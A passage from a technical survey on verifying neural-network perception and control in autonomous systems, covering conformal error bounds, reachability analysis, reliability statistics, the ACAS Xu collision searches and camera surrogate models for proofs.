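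ηᵢ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − αᵢ)⌉-th smallest score in region i, with α₁ + … + α_M = α

By the union bound, a new run stays within the bounds of all the regions it visits with probability at least 1 − α. The union bound adds up one failure probability per region instead of one per time step. With seven regions and α = 0.05 split equally among them, 139 calibration runs are enough for finite bounds.

The bounds form a perception contract, in which M(s) contains every estimate within ηᵢ of the true value. The engineer then uses reachability analysis to compute, for each time step, a set containing every state the system can reach with errors inside the contract. A run can leave these sets only after a perception error has exceeded its bound, so it stays inside them with probability at least 1 − α. If the sets contain no unsafe state, the run is safe with at least the same probability. A target for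 whole runs lets the safety proof cover at least 95 percent of runs from start to finish, unlike DaRePC's target for single estimates.

A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions. It starts with 1,000 random divisions, keeps the better half, and combines and randomly changes those to produce new ones. A division scores well if its bounds are small in states the system visits often and in states early in the run, because early errors have more time to grow. In the first version, all regions get equal shares of α. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by letting the algorithm choose the shares too. A region where a few runs have extreme errors can then get a larger share, which may lower its bound considerably. The engineer needs one set of runs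 for these choices and another for the bounds, because reusing runs would invalidate the guarantee. All runs must use the finished system's controller, since a different one would lead the vehicle through different states.

Dividing the state space slows the reachability analysis. If a reachable set extends over two regions, the analysis has to follow each part separately with its own error bound, and each part may split again. When there are too many of these branches, Geng and colleagues' algorithm groups those whose centers are close together and encloses each group in one larger set. The larger sets still contain every reachable state, but also some that the system cannot reach.

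### The mountain car

Both studies tested the method on a standard simulation in which a weak car must back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the opposite hill. A network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image, and a second, much smaller network controls the thrust. Waite and colleagues gave the controller the true velocity because a single image does not show it.

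The experiment used 4,000 simulated runs of up to 90 steps, with blurred images that made the errors much larger at some positions than at others. It used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds, and 2,000 to test them. The perception network had not seen blur during training, but the guarantee still holds because the calibration and test runs had the same blur. The guarantee would not cover blur that appeared only in operation.

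Geng and colleagues report these results for equal shares of α and for the best time-based bounds:

| Bounds | Sum of set widths over 90 steps | Largest width | Computing time (hours) | Test runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116.4 | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107.3 | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| Time-based | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

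With seven regions, the sets were 21 percent narrower in total than with time-based bounds, but the computation took about five times as long. With only two regions, the results were much worse than with time-based bounds. Letting the algorithm choose the shares made almost no difference with seven regions. The 94.2 percent is consistent with the guarantee, because chance deviations of about 0.7 percentage points are normal with this many calibration and test runs.

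The largest width depends on both the number of regions and where their boundaries lie. In the comparison by Waite and colleagues, it was 0.115 for the optimized regions, 0.203 for seven regions of equal size, and 0.939, about half of the whole track, for a single error bound covering all positions.

The 95 percent guarantee applies to runs from the whole range of starting positions used in calibration, and it may not hold for part of that range. Waite and colleagues calibrated on runs that started between −0.55 and −0.45, but calculated the set sizes for starts between −0.51 and −0.49. Only a fifth of all runs start in this narrower range. The guarantee allows 5 percent of all runs to exceed their bounds, and if all of those runs started in the narrower range, a quarter of the runs from that range would exceed their bounds. To get a 95 percent guarantee for the narrower range, an engineer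 would have to calibrate on runs that start there.

### The racing car

The second test by Geng and colleagues used a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that drives around a hallway corner. A network uses 21 laser distance readings to estimate how far the car's position and heading deviate from a reference path. A filter then combines this estimate with earlier ones. The controller always steers 15 degrees to one side or the other, depending on the sign of the combined deviation. As with the racing drone, the filter makes errors depend on how the car reached its current state, but scoring whole runs accounts for this.

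Of 4,000 runs with 50 steps each, 1,000 served to choose the regions, 1,000 to calculate the bounds, and 2,000 to test them. Most of the large errors occurred near the corner. The results with optimized shares of α, compared with two versions of the time-based bounds, were:

| Bounds | Total area of the sets (m²) | Smallest distance to a wall (cm) | Computing time (hours) | Test runs within bounds |
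|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regions | 2.596 | 16.55 | 225.7 | 97.1% |
| 9 regions | 2.456 | 20.95 | 212.5 | 97.5% |
| Time-based, 200 runs for weights | 2.469 | 19.82 | 195.5 | 94.6% |
| Time-based, 300 runs for weights | 2.479 | 19.99 | 198.0 | 94.7% |

The advantage over time-based bounds was small here, at half a percent of the area and one centimeter of distance from the wall. This is probably because the runs all start in a small box with the same throttle, so the cars reach the corner at similar times. In traffic, time would predict where the errors occur much less accurately, because one car may wait at a light and another may not. The bounds for the nine regions held in more than the required 95 percent of runs because the union bound adds up the probabilities of violations in different regions as if they never happened in the same run.

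The limit on branches mattered more than the choice of bounds. With at most 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours but proved a distance of only 9 centimeters from the wall. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and proved 20.95 centimeters. Raising the limit to 500 increased the time to 336 hours without improving the distance. It is therefore worth starting with a low limit and raising it until the result that matters for safety stops changing.

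### How much evidence a very low failure rate needs

With α = 0.05, a car that makes ten trips a day may exceed its error bound on one trip every two days, on average, and the safety proof does not apply to those trips. Safety requirements often call for far lower rates.

The 3/n rule for error-free test images also applies to runs, because n independent runs that each fail with probability p all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when p = 3/n. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails, a tester therefore needs about three million runs without a failure. If each run lasts five minutes, a single vehicle would have to drive nonstop for more than 28 years. If one failure occurs, the required number of runs rises to about 4.7 million.

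Conformal prediction does not reduce the number of runs needed. With α = 0.000001, it needs at least 999,999 runs to give a finite bound, and with that many there is a 37 percent chance that more than one in a million future runs will exceed the bound. Reducing this chance to 5 percent still takes about three million runs.

The runs also have to be independent. A thousand runs on the same road on the same afternoon share the same light and road surface, so they may provide little more evidence than a few runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the statistics to tests whose outcomes may depend on the outcome of the preceding test. Simulation makes millions of runs practical, and importance sampling includes rare dangerous scenes more often, then corrects for this when calculating the failure rate. That rate applies to the simulator, and someone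 still has to show that it carries over to the road.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can never confirm the failure rates required of such software. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. It would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

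They also examined two ways around this. The first is to correct faults as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In data from one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the required level, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining can change its output on any image.

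The second is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the system follows the majority, and each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, the calculated rate is more than 300 times too low, and a year of testing will probably not reveal the error. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program, in which joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Multiplying the failure rates of a camera and a laser sensor has the same problem, since heavy rain can impair both.

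### Starting from prior evidence

Later researchers have mostly accepted that testing alone cannot demonstrate such extreme reliability. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) agrees, and proposes combining testing with other evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Zhao, Salako and colleagues, calculates how much this helps. Its benchmark is the fatality rate of human drivers in the United States in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The usual calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe.

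Zhao and colleagues start from the assessor's confidence θ, before any road test, that the car meets a stricter engineering goal ε. They make no other assumption about the likely failure rates, apart from a minimum that no car can go below, and always use the least favorable possibility. After n miles without a fatality, the confidence that the fatality rate is at most p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

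If the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. The starting odds are 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. An assessor who starts out only 10 percent confident needs 476 million miles, more than in the usual calculation. No amount of driving supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal.

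This reduces the amount of testing, but the 90 percent needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from a simple backup system without learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional means. That approach seems right for perception too. About 3,000 independent runs without a violation can show that a network exceeds its error limit in fewer than one run in 1,000. If the system needs a much lower failure rate, the rest of the evidence should come from a part that engineers can analyze without relying on the network.

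After one fatality, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles for the same claim.

A log of perception errors should also record the direction and size of each violation, since only overestimates endanger the braking car. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. A skeptical assessor may believe that when a good monitor fails, it almost always raises a false alarm. One missed danger then convinces this assessor that the monitor is not good, and no number of later successes restores confidence. If the log records only "one failure", the same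 assessor regains confidence after enough further successes, although the monitor is no better. Salako and Muhammad conclude that leaving out such details can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

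## Verifying a neural controller together with the system it steers

A limit on perception error makes a system safe only if the controller acts safely on every estimate within that limit. When the controller is a neural network, engineers can't establish this by reading its code, so they need tools that analyze the network together with the physical system. Most of these tools assume the network receives a few exact physical quantities, such as distances and speeds. Verifying a controller that works directly from images also requires a model of the camera.

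### ACAS Xu and rules about a single output

The aircraft collision-avoidance network described earlier belongs to ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a large table. For an early prototype, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in a thousandth of the space. Every second, the system chooses a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network receives the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It advises either no turn or a left or right turn, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

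Researchers have checked these networks against rules such as φ3, which requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This is an open-loop property because it concerns a single run of the network. The requirement that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other is a closed-loop property because it covers the whole encounter.

Like the braking controller with the 20-meter threshold, a controller that satisfies φ3 at every step can still cause a collision. For example, it might alternate between strong left and strong right turns every second. At 800 feet per second, an aircraft flown this way for 20 seconds moves only about 420 feet sideways, which is not enough to get out of the way. A rule against reversing the turn would exclude this controller, but would still allow one that turns too late.

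### Searching backward from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop under assumptions that favor the system. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are exact, and the system's aircraft follows every advisory immediately and perfectly. A real system must handle worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. It ends in a collision if they are within 500 feet horizontally when no vertical separation is left.

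Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them, which they call state quantization. Each network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and running it on an input shows what it does there, whatever its size or architecture. To avoid running every input, the search starts from the collisions and works backward:

1. Divide the collision states into cells. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cells.
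2. For each cell, calculate the exact set of states one second earlier from which a given advisory leads into the cell.
3. Run the networks on every grid point in that set, and keep only the points where they actually give this advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter can end in the cell. If one of them is more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, the rounded system has an encounter that ends in a collision.

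Bak and Tran then replayed such encounters with the original networks, without rounding. Whenever the original system avoided the collision, they halved the grid spacing for one of the quantities and searched again.

For the full range of speeds, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get away. In another, a faster intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the system turns it back in. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and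 Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the collision. A designer could avoid the jump by giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle instead.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove the system safe when its own aircraft flies faster. They succeeded for speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, using a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees and checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. For 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision when using the original networks.

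The proof covers only the system with rounding. A manufacturer could build the rounding step into the product, though this would usually make the advisories slightly worse. Without that step, the original networks remain unproved even at high speed. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer between checks, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

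They also compared the search with random simulation, using 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters, when their vertical separation was shrinking. Collisions in the second case are rarer partly because the aircraft must also reach the same altitude at the right moment. In 150 million of these encounters, no collision involved an own speed above 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964.

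Earlier evaluations of the system compared the number of near collisions with and without it. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, for example by turning the aircraft back into the intruder's path. A safety case should therefore count the collisions a system causes separately from those it fails to prevent.

### Forward reachability in one dimension

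Most other tools work forward from the starting states and enclose the network's output instead of running it on every input. As an example, let s be a vehicle's distance from a target line, with s between −1 and 1 at the start. The controller is a network with two neurons, and the second line gives the dynamics:

- π(s) = max(0, −s) − max(0, s)
- s′ = s + 0.1 · π(s)

The network's output always equals −s, so s shrinks by 10 percent at every step. A tool that does not recognize this simplification can proceed as follows:

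1. Enclose the network's output. Each neuron produces a value between 0 and 1, so π(s) is between −1 and 1.
2. Move the set through the dynamics. Adding 0.1 times the output range to the state range gives −1.1 to 1.1.
3. Repeat from the new set. The next range is −1.21 to 1.21.

The computed set grows, even though every actual run gets closer to the line, because the calculation treats the state and the network's output as independent. It therefore includes the case s = 1 and π(s) = 1, but the network outputs −1 when s = 1.

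Tools can reduce this error by bounding the output with straight lines that depend on s. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a widely used tool that does this. It replaces each neuron with an upper and a lower line and combines them, working back from the output to the input. For this network, one choice of lines gives:

−s − 0.5 ≤ π(s) ≤ −s + 0.5

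The next state is then within 0.05 of 0.9s, so it lies between −0.95 and 0.95. The table shows the largest possible distance from the line after several steps, with new bounds at every step:

| Step | Actual | With straight-line bounds | With independent ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 6.73 |

If the vehicle is unsafe more than 1.5 from the line, the calculation with independent ranges cannot prove it safe at the fifth step, but this does not show that the vehicle is unsafe. Even the straight-line bounds get less accurate, from 6 percent too wide after one step to almost three times too wide after 20.

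Splitting the starting states at zero removes the remaining error. If s is positive, the first neuron always outputs 0 and the second outputs s, so the straight lines are exact. They are also exact if s is negative, with the neurons' roles reversed. Branch and bound automates this by computing bounds, splitting the regions where they are too loose, and computing them again. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of regions at once, but the number of regions may grow very quickly with the number of state variables.

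With two or more variables, the shape of the set also matters. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the square's area. A tool that draws a new box after each of ten such rotations ends up with 1,024 times the true area. More flexible shapes avoid some of this excess. Instead of drawing a new box at each step, a tool can also express the bounds over several steps in terms of the starting state, which researchers call symbolic reachability.

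### Branch and bound for the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to the network and the physical system together. Its tool, CLIPPER, links all time steps into one calculation. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the range of a single neuron or of a state variable, at the start or at a later step. In two tests with the same number of splits, the final sets were 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller when splits were allowed at later steps than when only the starting states were split.

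On discrete-time versions of 12 standard problems, CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold and computed reachable sets for the four systems that violate theirs. It took 0.5 seconds to verify a car with adaptive cruise control, which has six state variables, over 50 steps. A simplified car with four variables took 79 seconds over 50 steps, compared with 3,941 seconds for an older solver. CLIPPER was inconclusive for a quadrotor with 12 variables and a docking spacecraft with four. It was also slower than the tool CORA on problems where the vehicle's heading rotates the set of states, probably because CLIPPER reports boxes and CORA uses more flexible shapes.

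### Meeting in the middle

Forward analysis loses precision over time because each step starts from the previous step's approximation. Backward analysis has the same problem unless the calculation is exact, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. A tool can shorten both calculations by running one forward from the starting states and the other backward from the unsafe states until they meet.

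*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks without rounding. If disturbances can affect the system, the backward step has to distinguish states that may reach a region from states that must reach it. To prove that a vehicle avoids an obstacle, the tool needs a set containing every state from which some disturbance could lead to the obstacle. To prove that the vehicle reaches a goal, it needs a set containing only states from which every disturbance leads to the goal. The proofs remain valid if the first set is too large or the second is too small, but errors in the opposite direction can invalidate them.

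Combining forward and backward analysis, as FABRIC does, helped only on some problems. For the simplified car over 50 steps with the largest network, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to prove both that the car reaches its goal and that it avoids the obstacle. FABRIC proved the two properties separately, in 385 and 409 seconds, or 794 in total. For a rotating aircraft with six variables over ten steps, FABRIC was up to 1.75 times as fast on avoidance but slower on the goal, and took up to twice as long for both together. On an easy problem with four variables, the backward steps only added time. It therefore makes sense to try forward analysis first and add backward steps if the last part of the run is preventing a proof.

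### What tools could verify in 2026

Developers of such tools compare them every year on shared problems. In Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or specifications. These are some of the results:

| System | State variables | Duration and control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s, 50 steps | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3 s |
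| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s, 30 steps | Three tools proved it, in 3 to 7 s |
| Simplified car | 4 | 10 s, 50 steps | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s, 50 steps | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s, 20 steps | Three tools found a violation, in 2 to 7 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s, 500 steps | One tool proved it for a smaller starting region, in 227 s |
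| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s, 40 steps | No tool proved it |

The benchmarks were the same as in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), and the tools solved nearly the same problems, although one tool was several times faster on some of them. None of the networks had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The tools are therefore practical for small controllers over tens of steps, but the results give no reason to expect a proof for a large driving network.

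A problem with few variables can still be hard to verify. The docking spacecraft has only four, but its speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this nonlinear requirement. At the worst starting point, the speed is also only slightly below the limit (0.396 against 0.403), so even a small approximation error is enough to put the computed speed over it. One tool did prove the requirement when the range of starting velocities was half as wide.

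The choice of training method can make a controller easier to verify. In one benchmark, two networks of the same size each steer a robot around an obstacle. The developers trained one in the usual way and the other on sets of nearby states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. An engineer who plans to prove a closed-loop property should therefore consider how the training method will affect the proof.

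Assumptions about how people respond also affect the result. In VerticalCAS, a related collision-avoidance system that gives climb and descent advisories, the pilot can choose among several accelerations that comply with an advisory. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the tools proved ten steps safe if the pilot always chooses the middle value, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the value that brings the aircraft closer together. A contract for the advisory network needs to state which pilot responses it covers.

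A proof is also specific to a control period and a model of motion, so the contract should state both. For a pendulum whose controller updates every 0.05 seconds, three of four tools proved the specification. The fourth assumed continuous updates and found a violation. The specification also fails in the discrete-time version that Akinwande and colleagues used, which advances the pendulum in straight-line steps of 0.05 seconds.

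### Certificates

Reachability analysis covers a fixed number of steps. A certificate can cover unlimited time, because it gives a reason why no single step can make things worse. It is a function of the state that an engineer checks once over a whole region. For stability, it is a Lyapunov function V, as in the landing contracts, here with the value zero at the target and positive values everywhere else. In discrete time it must satisfy:

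V(s′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(s), for every s in the region, with κ between 0 and 1

In the one-dimensional example, V(s) = s² works. Since s′ = 0.9s, V(s′) = 0.81 · V(s), so κ can be 0.19. This inequality proves that the vehicle keeps approaching the line indefinitely, while the table covers only 20 steps.

The region has to be an invariant, since the inequality is useless once the system has left the region where it holds. Verification tools usually work on boxes, but a system may leave a box through a corner even while V is falling. Li, Zhong and colleagues therefore use the states inside a box B where V is below some limit ρ, and check that every s in B satisfies:

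V(s) ≥ ρ, or both V(s′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(s) and s′ is in B

A state with V below ρ then leads to another such state in the box. V often doesn't fall near the edges of the box even when a valid region exists inside, so the simpler requirement that V fall everywhere in the box would often fail. Very close to the target, both sides of the inequality are almost zero and approximation errors dominate. For continuous-time systems, the tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues excludes a small neighborhood of the target and proves that the system enters that neighborhood and stays there.

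If the system only has to stay safe, a barrier function h is enough. It is positive or zero in a chosen set of states that includes no unsafe state, and negative outside it. In continuous time, the condition is:

rate of change of h(s) ≥ −α · h(s), for every s with h(s) ≥ 0, with α > 0

The function h may fall quickly deep inside the set but must not fall at the boundary, where it is zero, so the system cannot leave.

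Finding V or h is difficult. Researchers often train a second network to serve as the function, together with the controller, and add any violations that a verifier finds to the training data. The proof depends only on the verifier's check, so the second network does not need to be trustworthy. But if no candidate passes, the system may still be safe, and the engineer does not know whether to look for a better certificate or a better controller. Reachability analysis is usually the better choice for a task with a fixed end, such as a landing, while a certificate is worth the extra work when the system runs indefinitely.

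A certificate can also show how much perception error the controller tolerates. Li, Zhong and colleagues give a version in which a disturbance may raise the limit on V(s′) by at most ν. The system stays in the region if ν ≤ κ · ρ, because the guaranteed decrease at the edge then makes up for the disturbance.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the controller receives s + w instead of s, where the perception error w is at most r in either direction. The next state is then 0.9s − 0.1w. To keep the vehicle within 1.5 of the line, the worst-case distance, 0.9 · 1.5 + 0.1r, must be at most 1.5. This holds when r ≤ 1.5, so the perception contract can permit errors of up to 1.5. However, a constant error that large could keep the vehicle 1.5 from the line indefinitely, so a requirement to approach the line needs a smaller r.

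## Verifying with a learned model of the camera

To prove a closed loop safe, a verification tool needs a formula or a network for every part of it. The camera has neither, because nobody can write down the function g that turns the true state s and the scene conditions e into an image. Researchers therefore replace g with a camera surrogate ĝ, a model that computes an image from the state and a few extra numbers z, called latents. One step of the loop becomes:

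s′ = f(s, π(h(ĝ(s, z)))), for some z in a chosen range Z

The surrogate, the perception component and the controller now form a single network that takes s and z as inputs instead of pixels. For an aircraft that taxis using 8-by-16-pixel images, this replaces 128 inputs with four. Reachability analysis can then treat the system like any other system with a neural controller. A successful proof covers every starting state in the chosen set and every z in Z at every step.

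The proof covers only the images that the surrogate ĝ can produce, so the choice of ĝ determines both what is proved and how hard the proof is to find.

### Cameras with an equation

For simple scenes, the surrogate comes from geometry. In an image from a pinhole camera with a focal length of F pixels, an object of width w at distance x is F · w/x pixels wide. With F = 800, a car 1.8 meters wide takes up 72 pixels at 20 meters and 57.6 pixels at 25 meters. A proof for all distances from 20 to 25 meters therefore has to cover every width from 57.6 to 72 pixels.

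Mitra and colleagues describe two methods of this kind. NNLander-VeriF rewrites the pinhole geometry of one runway as a neural network and joins it to the landing controller, so each runway needs its own model. The second method builds the scene from triangles and groups the camera positions that produce identical images. It took about an hour on the largest road scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges.

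*Abstract Rendering* (2025) uses Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as many soft-edged blobs that software usually fits to photographs. It computes bounds that contain every image a camera could take from a continuous range of positions, and it runs 2 to 14 times as fast as the only earlier method for triangle scenes.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) let each object move separately. They give each object a mask that marks its pixels and a rule that links its movement to the state. For a two-link robot arm, the first link rotates, and the second rotates while following the end of the first. The method bounds each pixel for each object and then blends the objects into one image. For 100-by-100-pixel color images, this took 4 to 26 seconds on three standard control simulations, and the final bounds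 tended to be looser than for smaller images.

These proofs cover every image that the drawn scene can produce for the given range of positions, but not effects missing from the drawing, such as reflections or dirt on the lens. Geometric models therefore suit runway markings and lane lines much better than busy streets.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from examples to generate images. A generator produces images, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the training images, and each improves by competing with the other. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a GAN to model the camera for a small version of TaxiNet, the taxiing network. Their 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-meter stretch of runway. Two latents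 were meant to capture what position and heading leave out, such as whether a dash of the center line is in view.

The first generator was too complex for the verification tool, so they trained a simpler network to imitate it. When they trained the simpler network against the discriminator instead, it seemed to generate only images of the gaps between the dashes. A proof based on that network would have covered hardly any images with a dash in front of the aircraft.

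With the better generator, Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, it gets close to the center within 16 seconds and remains there.

Before the proof, they reduced the range of the latents from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator drew flawed images near the limits. This was sensible, but these latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which real conditions the proof no longer covers. As a check, they computed how far each training image is from the closest image the generator can draw, and the smaller range made little difference to these distances. However, this check uses images from the same 200 meters, so it cannot detect missing conditions such as rain or dusk.

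### One image per state

Latents also make verification harder, because the analysis has to cover their whole range at every step. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes them by using a world model that generates exactly one image for each state. On four simulated tasks, the bounds on the safety margin computed with this model were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those computed with a GAN.

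Part of this gain comes from a weaker proof, which covers only one image for each distance from an obstacle. A real camera 20 meters away produces different images at noon and at dusk. If the training images for a state differ, the model learns something like their average, which the camera may never produce. A deterministic model is a reasonable choice for a robot in a room with constant light, but not for a car outdoors.

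### Latents that stand for physical conditions

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues published a stochastic world model that keeps the latents but gives them a physical meaning. For color images of a road, the only latent is the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The data came from 240 drives in the CARLA simulator, each with the sun at a fixed altitude. The proof allows the altitude to change or stay the same at every step, so it also covers perception errors that last for the whole drive, unlike a Markov chain that draws each image's error independently.

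An engineer can compare "sun altitude from 0 to 90 degrees" with the operational design domain, but cannot do the same with a GAN's latents. The proof does not cover rain, another road or a change in the sun's compass direction, since no latent represents them. For a given state, the model computes eight patterns, and the altitude affects only how strongly each one contributes and how bright the result is. This keeps the obstacle in place when the light changes, but makes it hard for the model to represent glare that moves across the image as the sun sinks.

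| Surrogate | Images the proof covers | Likely omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric model | All views of a drawn scene from a range of positions | Anything the drawing leaves out |
| GAN | All images the generator draws for a range of unnamed latents | Conditions missing from the training images; nobody can tell which from the latents |
| Deterministic world model | One image per state | All variation in light, weather and background |
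| Stochastic world model | All images the model draws for a range of named conditions | Conditions without a latent; effects the model draws badly |

### The emergency-braking benchmark

Researchers have compared these methods most directly on a braking problem from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024). A car approaches a stopped vehicle. Twenty times a second, a perception network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a learned controller chooses the braking force from this estimate and the car's true speed. Starting distances up to 60 meters and speeds up to 30 m/s are divided into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 meters by 0.3 m/s. A cell is verified if the car stops in time from every state in it, whatever images the surrogate produces. It is falsified if a simulation started from any state in it ends in a collision.

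| Surrogate | Verification by | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grayscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grayscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, color | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the falsified cells fail because the car starts without enough distance to stop, not because of the perception network. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/15.86 meters to stop. In nearly a third of the starting states, the available distance is shorter than this, so the car would crash even with perfect perception.

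Cai and colleagues' method leaves many cells undecided because it rounds the reachable set outward to whole cells. A slow car covers only a small part of a cell in a twentieth of a second, but the rounded set grows by a whole cell and eventually reaches the obstacle. When they rounded after every step, they could not verify any cells. Rounding after every third step gave the 2,669 in the table. Reducing the control rate from 20 to 5 times a second made the car brake slightly worse but lowered the undecided share from 38.7 to 3.5 percent, so the design that is easier to prove safe is not always the safer one.

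Akinwande and colleagues first searched for collisions by simulation, then combined several kinds of reachability analysis. Working forward from the starting states verified 2,208 cells, and splitting the problem into smaller parts and tightening the bounds verified another 551. Most of the remaining 3,777 needed a calculation that also worked backward from the collision. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours were spent on cells that the earlier method had left undecided. The calculation uses ordinary 32-bit numbers, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that it is immune to rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

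On color images, the procedure decided over 80 percent of the cells. It had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that a complete result would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The color GAN from the original benchmark did not fit in their GPU's memory.

The images are tiny. If 32 pixels covered a 90-degree field of view, a car 1.8 meters wide would be about half a pixel wide at 60 meters. The benchmark crops its images, which makes the car appear larger, but a production camera has thousands of times as many pixels.

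The type of perception network also affects how much can be verified. The original color benchmark uses attention, an operation that relates every part of the image to every other part, and verification tools bound it poorly. The color results above are for a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image. In a separate test with about 10 GPU-hours for each network, the procedure verified 120 cells for the convolutional network, 55 for an attention network of similar size, and 10 for an attention network as large as the original. The large attention network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 meters compared with 0.38 for the other two. An engineer may have to choose between a network that is easier to verify and one that estimates distances better.

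### How closely the surrogates match

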